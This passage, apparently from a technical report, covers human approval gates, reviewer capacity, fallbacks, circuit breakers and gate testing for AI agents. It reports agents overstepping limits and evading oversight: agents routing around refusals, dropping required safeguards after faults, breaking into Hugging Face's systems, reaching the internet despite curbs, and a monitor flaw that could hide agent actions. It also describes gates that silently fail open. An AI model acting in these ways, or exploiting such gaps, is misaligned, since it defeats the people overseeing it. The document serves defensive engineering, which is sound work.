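The summary can also mislead. It comes from a monitor that traces where each file's contents came from, and if the trace is wrong, a confidently worded summary may persuade the reviewer to approve. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately as an automatic gate for two small open models. It reduced unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs for one model, and from 58 to 7 for the other. With the gate, each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The researchers suggest blocking clear violations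 automatically and asking a person only when the monitor lacks evidence, with a statement of what is missing. That seems a better use of a reviewer than asking them to confirm everything, but the researchers did not test it.

Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts also state whether an action can be undone and how. This would have helped in the PocketOS case only if the request had reached a person.

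### Plans, staged changes and second reviewers

Approving a plan lets the user review one substantial document instead of many small requests. But the agent hasn't yet chosen its actions at that point. A plan to "remove unused storage" may be reasonable, while the command that follows deletes the wrong disk. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. Plan approval offers protection only if the harness also checks each call against the plan. Anthropic's 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but no corresponding test measures how many dangerous plans they catch.

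Another approach moves the review to the end. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that stages an agent's changes, keeping them apart from the user's real files until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. These tests show that bad changes remain reversible, but not whether a tired user would notice three of them in a long list. Staging also can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS still asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files.

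Yan suggests that reversible actions go ahead after a countdown, during which the user can cancel. Her experiment didn't include a countdown. It would spare users from clicking "approve", but it would protect only those who are watching.

A harness could also require two approvals, as banks do for large transfers. Neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues tested this, but their figures allow a rough estimate. With the short description, one reviewer approved 55% of harmful requests. If two reviewers decided independently, both would approve about 30% of harmful requests and about 84% of harmless ones. A single reviewer who saw the user's restriction and the full log did about as well, and took about as long as the two would together. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved will probably check less carefully, and both will miss whatever the prompt leaves out. Giving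 one reviewer better information therefore looks safer than adding a second. If a company does use two people, each should decide before seeing the other's answer.

A refusal needs to make clear what it rules out. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route was consistent with the refusals. A prompt could offer two separate ways to refuse: "don't run this command", which leaves other methods open, and "don't touch this data", which should rule them out.

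### When requests arrive faster than people can review them

Suppose a company's agents escalate 50 actions an hour to two reviewers, who each take three minutes per action. The reviewers clear 40 an hour, so the backlog grows by 10 every hour. After an eight-hour day, 80 actions are waiting, and a new one will wait two hours for a reviewer.

The company could deny any action that has waited 30 minutes for review. The backlog would then reach 20 actions after two hours and stop growing. After that, every action a reviewer reads would have waited almost half an hour, and 10 an hour would expire unread, for a total of 60 by the end of the day. Denying these 60 would block any harmful actions among them, but most are probably harmless. In the earlier cost model, a needless block costs $20 and a review costs $5, so the denials would cost up to $1,200 a day, while a third reviewer would cost $800.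 If the gate instead allowed actions on timeout, 60 escalated actions a day would run without human review.

In many offices the reviewers would clear the backlog by speeding up, since they only need to cut each review from three minutes to 2.4. A manager who watches the length of the queue would then think the system was healthy, even if the reviewers had stopped opening the log. Catching this requires measuring the quality of the reviews, for instance by planting test cases in the queue.

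Matching capacity to the average number of requests isn't enough either, because requests arrive in bursts. For a single reviewer who can handle μ cases an hour, with cases arriving at random at an average rate of λ an hour and review times that vary randomly, the average wait is

*W* = λ / [μ(μ − λ)].

If the reviewer can handle 20 cases an hour, the average wait is 3 minutes when 10 cases arrive an hour, 27 minutes when 18 arrive, and 57 minutes when 19 arrive. Keeping the wait short requires leaving the reviewer idle for part of the day.

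Sending fewer cases can also make each review better. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a capacity *C* and then tires. The reviewer's reliability at the ℓ-th case is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions by case 50 and a fifth from case 65 onwards. A model scored 125 actions for risk, and Turan varied the score at which an action went to the reviewer:

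| Capacity *C* | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through | The same, escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse in each case because the reviewer spent attention on low-risk actions and had less left for dangerous ones. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed, and no human reviewers took part. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports the direction of the curve, but those testers were far from perfect even when fresh. Turan also labeled two-thirds of his 125 actions dangerous, so the best shares to escalate don't apply to ordinary traffic.

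Turan's gate can only allow an action or escalate it. A real gate can also deny actions without using a reviewer's time. In the example with two reviewers, the company could set the gate to deny actions that agents can easily do another way, and could correct the rules that cause the most false alarms. If these steps removed 15 of the 50 requests an hour, the two reviewers could keep up without rushing. If they also reviewed the actions with the largest possible loss first, any timeouts would fall on the cases where a mistaken denial or a delay matters least.

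### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants and AI in certain medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to intervene or stop the system.

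Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight that suits the system's risk, autonomy and context, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action in advance. A monitor with a stop button may be enough for some systems but not others. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

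The article sets no minimum catch rate, and Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules give little indication of whether overseers can realistically meet them. For example, it is easier to document that overseers are aware of automation bias than that they resist it. A company can't tell from the approval log whether someone who approves 97% of requests is providing effective oversight or none.

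These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and delayed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An ordinary coding agent usually belongs to neither group, even if it can delete a company's production database.

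## Safe fallback and circuit-breaking

When nobody is free to review a blocked action, the harness needs an automatic response. A safe fallback replaces only the blocked action and lets the agent's other work continue. For example, an email assistant might save a doubtful message as a draft instead of sending it. A circuit breaker also stops actions that no gate has blocked. It might disable all sending after the assistant's tenth doubtful message of the morning.

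### Returning the denial to the agent

The simplest fallback is to return the denial with a reason and let the agent choose a new action. Anthropic calls this deny-and-continue. In auto mode, the denial also includes an instruction for Claude to find a safer path and not to work around the block.

Anthropic argues that deny-and-continue, which blocks the call but lets the agent keep working, makes the classifier's false alarms tolerable. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 300 harmless calls has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. If each one ended the session, few long tasks would finish. Under deny-and-continue, a false alarm usually requires one retry.

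Tests on AgentDojo and the airline tasks showed that an agent doesn't always find another way to complete its task after the gate blocks an action. A persistent agent may also keep looking for a way around the block, so the safety of deny-and-continue depends on how well the gate covers whatever the agent tries next.

### Drafts, read-only access and rollback

Saving a draft is a good fallback for messages, because a person can still send it later. The tool's result has to state that the message was saved, not sent. Otherwise the agent may tell the user it was sent, and the user may rely on that. Somebody also has to check the drafts folder, or a reply with a deadline will miss it. Publishing to a staging system is a similar fallback for code, and Santos-Grueiro's agents usually used it when they lost permission to publish to production.

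If the doubt is about the agent more than any one action, the harness can withdraw every tool that changes something. The agent can still look things up and explain what remains to be done. But reading can disclose private data, so a read-only mode should also limit what the agent may read. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that does this for databases. When the normal access check failed, the system let the agent finish the query through a restricted view containing only the rows and columns the user was allowed to read.

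A rollback depends on the earlier state having been saved at the right time. Ma and colleagues point out that copying a file before editing it preserves the original, while copying it afterwards preserves only the edited version. Both sequences contain the same two operations and leave a backup file. A rollback of several steps should normally run in reverse order. If an agent opened a customer account and then issued an invoice to it, the harness should cancel the invoice before closing the account. A rollback can also erase work others have done since the save, so it needs a check like any other write.

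### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers use a stricter form of fallback. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs a machine while a simple one stands by. The complex controller performs better, but engineers have verified only the simple one. A decision module watches the machine and switches to the simple controller when necessary.

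The switch has to come early enough. Let *S* be the set of acceptable states, and let *R* be the smaller set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine inside *S*. The module lets the complex controller take action *a* in state *x* only if

next(*x*, *a*) ∈ *R*.

A plane in a steep dive 50 metres above the ground hasn't crashed yet, so it is still in *S*, but no controller can save it. A module that waited for the plane to leave *S* would switch too late.

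In 2001 Sha illustrated the idea with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and the other slow but verified. The fast program sorts the list and passes it to the slow one. If the list is already in order, the slow program confirms this in one pass, and otherwise it sorts the list itself.

For an agent that handles refunds, the simple procedure might be an ordinary web form that pays only amounts matching an order. If the gate rejects the agent's proposal, the customer gets the form. The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can calculate *R* from the equations of flight, and nobody has such equations for a shell command. Designers can still apply the principle by letting the agent take a step only if a tested fallback would still work afterwards. For example, the agent may alter a table that has a verified backup, but may not delete the backup.

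### A migration halted halfway

All these fallbacks assume a safe state, which may not exist. Even stopping the agent, which people often assume is safe, can do harm. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's million customer records from an old database to a new one, deleting each record from the old database once it is copied. After 400,000 records, a gate rejects the next step. If the agent stops there, any program that reads only one database will miss some of the customers. Moving the records back would take another 400,000 writes by an agent whose work the gate has just rejected. Finishing the job would mean overriding the gate. Any of these options could do harm, so the choice should go to someone who knows how the shop's programs use the data.

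The remedy is to plan the migration so that it has safe stopping points. Programmers often divide the work like this:

| Stage | If the agent stops here |
|---|---|
| Write every new change to both databases | The old database is still complete |
| Copy the older records across and compare | The old database is still complete |
| Read from the new database, but keep writing to both | Programs can switch back |
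| Stop writing to the old database | The old database falls further out of date |
| Delete the old database | Only a backup offers a way back |

The strictest check belongs just before the agent stops writing to the old database, because until then the shop can easily go back. A breaker that trips mid-stage should normally let the agent finish the stage, unless the stage itself is causing the damage. Whoever takes over also has to know how far the agent got. In Ma and colleagues' system, if one step of a plan fails, the harness cancels the remaining steps and reports that only part of the plan ran.

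### Recovery that loses a protection

An agent can recover from a failure and finish the task but skip a safeguard. Suppose it has to scan a report for sensitive information, confirm that it has authorisation, then upload it. The scanner is down, so the agent uses a different upload tool and skips the scan. The report arrives, and the user has no reason to suspect a problem. Ma and colleagues call this a workflow security downgrade. The failure might be caused by an attacker or an ordinary outage.

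They tested seven models on 12 tasks that involved editing files, uploading documents or querying databases. Each task required a protection, such as a backup before an edit. No gate enforced it, so the agents had to follow the instructions. The researchers judged each run by the actual files, uploads and queries and ignored the agent's own account:

| | No faults | Random faults | Faults in the protective service |
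|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended normally | 251 | 247 | 249 |
| Lost a required protection | 33.5% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| Lost it after a fault | – | 9 (3.6%) | 41 (16.5%) |

Of the 50 runs that lost a protection after a fault, 39 still completed the task. A company that measured only task success would have counted those 39 as good runs.

The runs without faults are at least as worrying. A third of them lost a protection, so recovery explains only part of the problem. The models differed greatly. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but it worked without protection from the start in 25 of the 36 runs with faults in the protective service. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 such runs.

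Clearer error messages did not solve the problem. In a second experiment with four models, agents lost the protection after a fault in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported an explicit failure, and in 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown status. In 68 runs, the agent continued with an unprotected operation even after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

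Ma and colleagues' remedy is to attach each requirement to the effect, so that it applies whichever tool the agent uses. Let *O*(*a*, *s*) be the requirements for action *a* in state *s*. The gate works out which of them lack valid evidence,

*U* = {*o* ∈ *O*(*a*, *s*) : *o* has no valid evidence},

and allows the action only if *U* is empty. When the scanner fails, the scan stays in *U*, so switching to another upload tool gains the agent nothing. It can use a different scanner instead. The evidence covers one exact version of the file and one destination, much like the single-use approvals described earlier, so editing the file after the scan puts the scan back in *U*.

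In a third experiment, agents without the gate lost a protection 97 times in 288 scheduled runs. With it, they lost none in 576. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, a gate that covers every route should produce a zero here, so the more informative result is how many tasks the agents still finished. They compared a generic denial with one that told the agent how to satisfy the missing requirement. The tools were the same in both cases, and the first three calls to the protective service failed:

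| Tasks completed with protection | Generic denial | Denial with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 of 35 | 21 of 33 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 28 of 36 | 35 of 35 |

The confidence interval for GPT-4o mini's gain reaches zero, and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished nearly every task when given only the generic denial. Still, guidance takes little effort to add, and a weaker model may not find the permitted route without it.

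### Fail-open and fail-closed

A gate can crash or lose its connection, so it needs its own fallback. It can fail open and let actions proceed, or fail closed and stop them.

The case for failing closed is that a gate that doesn't respond provides no evidence that an action is safe, and most actions can wait. An attacker also has a reason to act while the gate is down. Ma and colleagues' scripted tests included an outage of the service that confirms authorisation. During the outage, a version of their system that relied on an earlier approval carried out all 16 operations, while a version that had to confirm the approval again refused all 16.

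The case for failing open is that gates usually crash because of bugs unrelated to whether the action is dangerous. Since most actions are harmless, a gate that stops everything mostly stops useful work. In the earlier cost example, with one harmful action in 1,000, allowing an action was cheaper than blocking it. The comparison reverses if harmful actions become more common during the outage, as they might if an attacker caused it.

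Reddy and colleagues let their τ²-bench airline gates fail open so that bugs in the gates wouldn't cause false blocks, which is reasonable when the bookings are simulated. Failing open would be riskier for a real airline, because the bookings that crash a gate are likely to be unusual and unforeseen by the gate's author. A gate that crashed on every call would also seem to approve everything, and only someone who read the error log would find out.

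Failing closed does the most harm when the blocked action would have prevented harm, as when an agent proposes to lock an account that an intruder is using.

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 is an example from outside AI. The servers that direct internet users to the company's sites would withdraw automatically if they lost contact with its data centres. This makes sense when one location fails, because the others take over. That day a maintenance command disconnected all the data centres at once. A bug stopped an audit tool from blocking the command. Every location then withdrew, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours. The disconnection had already done much of the damage, but by the company's account the withdrawal also disabled tools that engineers needed for the repair.

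Ma and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much failing closed limits agents. The gate issued generic denials while a protective service was failing, and GPT-4o mini finished only about a quarter of its tasks. A company should therefore choose whether to fail open or closed separately for each kind of action. Deleting data should fail closed, while locking a compromised account might fail open, with an alert to a person who can unlock it.

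### The breaker's three states

Programmers took the circuit breaker from electrical wiring. Michael Nygard popularised the pattern in his 2007 book *Release It!*, for programs that depend on other programs. If a shop's payment service stops responding, each purchase waits for an answer, and the waiting purchases pile up until the shop's own program fails too. A breaker between the two counts the failures and, after too many, refuses new calls immediately. As in wiring, a closed breaker lets the current through:

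| State | What happens to a call | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes through, and the breaker counts failures | Too many failures open the breaker |
| Open | The breaker refuses it at once | After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | A trial call goes through | Success closes the breaker; failure opens it again |

Nygard's breaker counts errors, but an agent's harmful action often succeeds without causing one, as with the silent failures in the airline tests. A breaker for agents therefore has to count something else, such as denials, deletions, money spent or alerts from a monitor.

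The timer is also wrong for many agents. An overloaded payment service may recover if the shop stops calling it for a minute, but an agent with planted instructions in its context will still have them after that minute. A person should decide when to try again, and each trial action should be reversible or individually approved by someone.

### Limits on denials

Claude Code's auto mode stops acting on its own after three denials in a row, or 20 in a session. Claude can then continue, but the user decides on each action, which resembles a circuit breaker's half-open state. When Claude Code runs from a script with no user present, the harness ends the process instead.

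Deny-and-continue needs such a limit because every retry is another chance for the gate to make a mistake. If a gate misses a share *m* of harmful attempts and the agent makes *k* of them, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*.

With auto mode's 17% miss rate, and assuming independent verdicts, the chance that the gate allows at least one call it should block is 17% for one attempt, 43% for three and 98% for 20. These figures are too high when the agent repeats the same call, which the gate will probably block again, and more realistic when each attempt takes a different form. The limit of three therefore looks useful. The limit of 20 is loose, but it does catch an agent whose denials are spread among permitted calls.

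False trips have the opposite pattern. If false alarms are independent and occur on 0.4% of harmless calls, the chance that any three given calls all trigger one is about one in 16 million. But a session reaches 20 false alarms after an average of 5,000 harmless calls. The user of a long session would then have to step in unnecessarily, and an unattended job would end, perhaps in the middle of a migration. A limit of 20 denials in the last 500 calls would suit long sessions better, since 500 harmless calls would produce about two false alarms on average.

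### Loops without a limit

An agent can also repeat a permitted call indefinitely, and a breaker that counts denials won't trip. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for such loops. Their program traces how model calls, tool calls and hand-offs between agents can lead back to one another. It reports a loop if no effective limit stops it from repeatedly reaching a costly step or adding to the agent's stored state.

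The search reported 74 loops, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects (0.7% of those searched). The true share is probably higher, because the search covers only loops that are visible in the code and misses agents that obey their limits but make no progress. The figure also doesn't measure how often these loops run out of control in practice.

One confirmed loop was in a project called Bisheng. Its code calls a model and, if the model asks for a web search, adds the request and a tool message to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends only when the model stops asking. Each call also includes everything added so far, so the total grows faster than the number of calls. If the conversation starts at *c* tokens and each call adds *d*, then *n* calls process

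*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

input tokens. With *c* at 2,000 and *d* at 1,000, ten calls process 65,000 tokens and 100 calls process 5.15 million.

Popular frameworks for building agents, such as LangChain and OpenAI's kit, let developers limit the number of iterations or turns. Hou and colleagues found that developers may leave the limit out, choose an ineffective one or put it outside the loop it should control. A limit of ten turns doesn't help if the endless loop is inside a single turn. A cap on a whole session's time or spending is cruder, but it works wherever the loop is.

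*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proposes limiting recovery through a fixed order of responses. The harness would first retry the failed step, then repair that part of the plan, and make a new plan only if both fail. The proposal has not been built, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

### Scope and reset

A breaker should stop everything that shares the suspected cause and as little else as possible. The last column of this table suggests who might reset it:

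| Scope | Suspected cause | Harmless work that stops | Who resets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Planted instructions, or a confused agent | One user's task | The user |
| Tool | A faulty tool or leaked credential | Every task that needs the tool | The tool's owner |
| Model | New behaviour in one model | Everything that model does | The team responsible for the model |
| Fleet | A weakness in an environment that agents share | All the agents' work | A senior person with authority over all of it |

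In 2026, OpenAI applied a circuit breaker to a single model by pausing internal access to the long-running model that had published its contest entry against instructions.

Thresholds have to grow with the number of agents they cover. Suppose a company's 200 agents each make 1,000 harmless calls a day, and the gate wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, or about 33 an hour. A limit of 20 denials, copied from a single session to the whole fleet, would stop every agent within 40 minutes. A limit of 60 an hour would cause a false trip about once in six years if the false alarms were independent. They often aren't, because one badly edited rule can block hundreds of harmless calls in a few minutes.

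A false trip stops useful work, and people who see frequent false trips learn to reset the breaker without investigating. The agent must not be able to reset it, and the decision should not rest only with someone who needs the agent running to meet a deadline. Whoever resets the breaker should know why it tripped and what has changed since, because otherwise the same cause will trip it again or, worse, continue unnoticed.

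### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier models' work in its research clusters, including runs that could execute code. This is probably the largest circuit breaker that a company has publicly described using on AI agents. OpenAI reported that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

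OpenAI then required staff to pause a training run or evaluation immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The rule fails closed, since uncertainty leads to a pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the rule covers reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI later extended it to all tool use by Astra, a more capable model. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it watches.

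On 20 September an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no live internet access reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). According to OpenAI's own report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped, because it had not stopped by itself. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, which is five times the limit in the August rule. People may take a breaker that hasn't tripped as a sign that all is well, so a broken one can delay their response. A drill might have exposed the fault earlier.

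OpenAI then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. The company would restart only after confirming that the gap was closed and carrying out further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, although the training had already penalised the behaviour.

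The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The 11 days appear to run from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the one affected run. OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, so that pause must have been somewhat shorter.

As a condition for restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them reach the live internet. Those routes would have remained open if the company had restarted as soon as it closed the original gap. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors.

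The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review earlier that year by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A circuit breaker that relies on the monitor's alerts would not have tripped on those actions. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

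## Testing the gate and its escalation paths before they are needed

A broken timeout rule, reviewer alert or circuit breaker can go unnoticed for months, because nothing uses it until something else has gone wrong. By contrast, if the program that runs an agent's tool calls breaks, the agent stops working and users notice within minutes. A gate that has denied nothing for a month may have received no harmful actions, or it may be allowing everything.

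*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of 40 open-source agents, found faults of this kind in some widely used agents. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional gate that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. Five of the six ways the gate's code can finish allow the call, including when the model's reply is empty, when the program can't parse the reply, and when the request to the model fails. Two later checks would block the call if the gate crashed, but they never do because the gate turns each failure into an ordinary "allow". In Skyvern, which operates web browsers, a policy engine denied a forbidden click in every test run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision. Neither fault is visible while everything else works, but one deliberate test would expose either.

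### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a trading firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in a morning. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg had run after that, it would have kept sending orders even once the customer's order was complete, but this did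 no harm for seven years.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code replaced older code called Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that reported the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

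When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff could see a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring tool didn't display the limit, raised no automatic alerts and couldn't stop orders. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

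In one attempt to repair the system while it was still trading, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers also still contained Power Peg, so more customer orders now triggered it. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. Knight also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

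Knight removed its latest update, which is often a sensible first response when a system fails after a change, but this restored the faulty version. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its staff had no agreed response to rehearse. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders even before anyone understood the cause, and a drill would probably have forced Knight to decide in advance who could do it.

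### How long a broken path stays broken

Safety engineers in industry have the same problem with equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, which may sit unused for years. They operate the valve on a schedule, which they call proof testing, and calculate how often it would fail if an emergency came. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, define the average probability of failure on demand as the chance that the equipment is in a failed state, averaged over the interval between tests. If silent faults occur at a constant rate λ and the tests are a time τ apart,

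PFD(avg) = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) d*t* = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ) ≈ λτ/2.

The probability that an escalation path is broken when it is needed is approximately λτ/2, where λ is the failure rate and τ is the interval between tests. On average, a fault occurs halfway between two tests, so the path stays broken for the other half of the interval. The approximation is good when λτ is small.

Suppose the path that alerts a reviewer silently breaks once in two years on average, so λ is 0.5 a year:

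| Time between tests | λτ/2 | Exact share of time broken |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 50% | 37% |
| One year | 25% | 21% |
| Three months | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| One month | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| One week | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With yearly tests, the path is broken about a fifth of the time, and on the day before a test the chance is 39%.

The calculation assumes that only tests reveal faults, each test finds every fault, and repairs are immediate and leave the path as good as new. It also assumes that emergencies are equally likely at any point in the test cycle. Software faults don't occur at a constant rate, because code doesn't wear out. The path breaks when somebody edits the code, a password expires or the only person on the alert list leaves the company, so a test soon after such a change is more useful than one on an arbitrary date.

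An incomplete test can undo most of the benefit of testing often. For example, a monthly test might confirm that the alert reaches the reviewer's phone but never check whether pressing "deny" has any effect. If the monthly test finds 80% of faults, and only a full test every two years finds the rest, the path is broken about 11% of the time, compared with 2% if the monthly test were complete.

The formula suits paths that real events rarely trigger. The industrial safety standard IEC 61511 has a separate category for equipment that must act often, which Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) discuss in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*. A gate that judges hundreds of calls a day is in constant use, so its error rates matter more than how long it might stay broken between drills. The formula is more useful for the gate's timeout rule, which may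 go unused for months.

### Testing the verdicts

Before giving the agent any work, the harness tests the gate by proposing an action that the current rules forbid. Toyoda and colleagues did this before every run of guardscope, their comparison of places to put a gate. A run began only after the gate had refused the action and its record of the denial had reached the collected log. Both conditions are necessary because an action can fail for reasons unrelated to the gate, such as a network outage, and software can decide to deny an action without the decision being enforced, as in Skyvern's policy engine.

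This readiness check shows that the gate is running, has loaded its rules and can block on that route. It takes only moments, so the harness can repeat it at every start and on each route that should have a gate. Operators can learn almost nothing from it about the gate's error rates. The test action must be harmless if the gate fails to block it, so an operator might ask to delete an empty storage volume created for the test.

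Each past incident can become a permanent test of the gate. For the PocketOS deletion, the test would call `volumeDelete` on a production volume that the user never named, with a harmless stand-in for the real service. Passing shows that the gate would now stop that call.

The tests should include variations on each recorded case, because a repair may fix only that case. Weng and colleagues patched 38 faults they had triggered. A test suite containing only the original attacks would then have passed, but 15 of the faults remained partly open. The SEC similarly criticised Knight for responding to earlier trading errors with only the changes needed to prevent the exact problem from recurring.

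An operator can also test a gate by replaying ordinary recordings through it. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a gate with formally verified rules, applied those rules to recorded customer-service episodes from agents that had no gate. Most of the calls that the rules would have denied were invalid (312) or came at the wrong time relative to other events (187). The replay found only 13 authorisation failures, which the paper treats as a minimum because a replay can't check whether the customer had consented. An agent running with the gate would also have changed course after the first denial, so the later calls in a recording might never have happened.

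A log-only trial can measure coverage as well as false positives if the operator compares the gate's log with the records of the services the agent used. An action that appears only in a service's records bypassed the gate. To estimate the false-negative rate, someone has to read a random sample of the calls the gate allowed. The operator should repeat the readiness check after turning enforcement on, because a gate left in log-only mode by mistake writes the same denials to its log as an enforcing gate.

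To test reviewers, the harness occasionally puts a dangerous-looking request, called a seeded case, in a reviewer's queue and discards it whatever the reviewer decides. Anthropic's study of paid testers used one such request per session, and the testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. In daily work, seeded cases measure what share of dangerous requests reviewers catch and whether this share falls late in a shift.

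Reviewers should know that test cases exist but be unable to pick them out. If the cases are too frequent, reviewers will be more suspicious than in ordinary work, and the catch rate will look too good. It will also look too good if managers punish every miss, because reviewers may then refuse anything unfamiliar. The operator should therefore also count refusals of harmless requests.

### Testing the response

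The remaining tests break part of the system on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) claims to be the first to systematically apply chaos engineering, the practice of causing failures in working systems to see whether they can handle them, to LLM agents. Later tools include AgentChaos, which alters the model's replies and is cited in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faults in the messages between agents. These projects mostly break something the agent depends on and measure how well the agent performs. Two studies from 2026, by Khan and by Xu, examine the controls around the agent, which is closer to what a gate operator needs.

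To test how the system handles a gate timeout, the operator cuts the connection to the gate and proposes an action. The operator must write down the correct result beforehand, or any result may seem acceptable. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) offers a workable specification. A high-risk action stops and goes to the front of an audit queue, while a lower-risk action may proceed if the system logs and escalates it. Repeated timeouts trip a circuit breaker.

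The test should also try an empty reply, a garbled reply and a crash, because Gemini CLI's gate would have passed a test of ordinary denials alone. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), on robots that take commands from a language model, warns that a controller must not carry out the model's raw command just because the gate has crashed. It allows a few emergency actions, such as stopping all motion, under separate rules. The test should confirm that these actions still work while the gate blocks everything else.

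To test how the gate handles an absent reviewer, someone submits a request while the usual reviewer is on holiday and lets it expire. This shows whether a deputy receives the request and whether the harness applies the rule for unanswered requests.

The test should pair the request that needs approval with another action in the same step, because of a fault that Khan (2026) describes in *Stop Means Stop*. Suppose a model proposes both a refund that needs approval and an email telling the customer that the refund is on its way. The harness holds the refund, but it may send the email while the reviewer is still deciding. If the reviewer then refuses the refund, the customer has already been told that it is coming.

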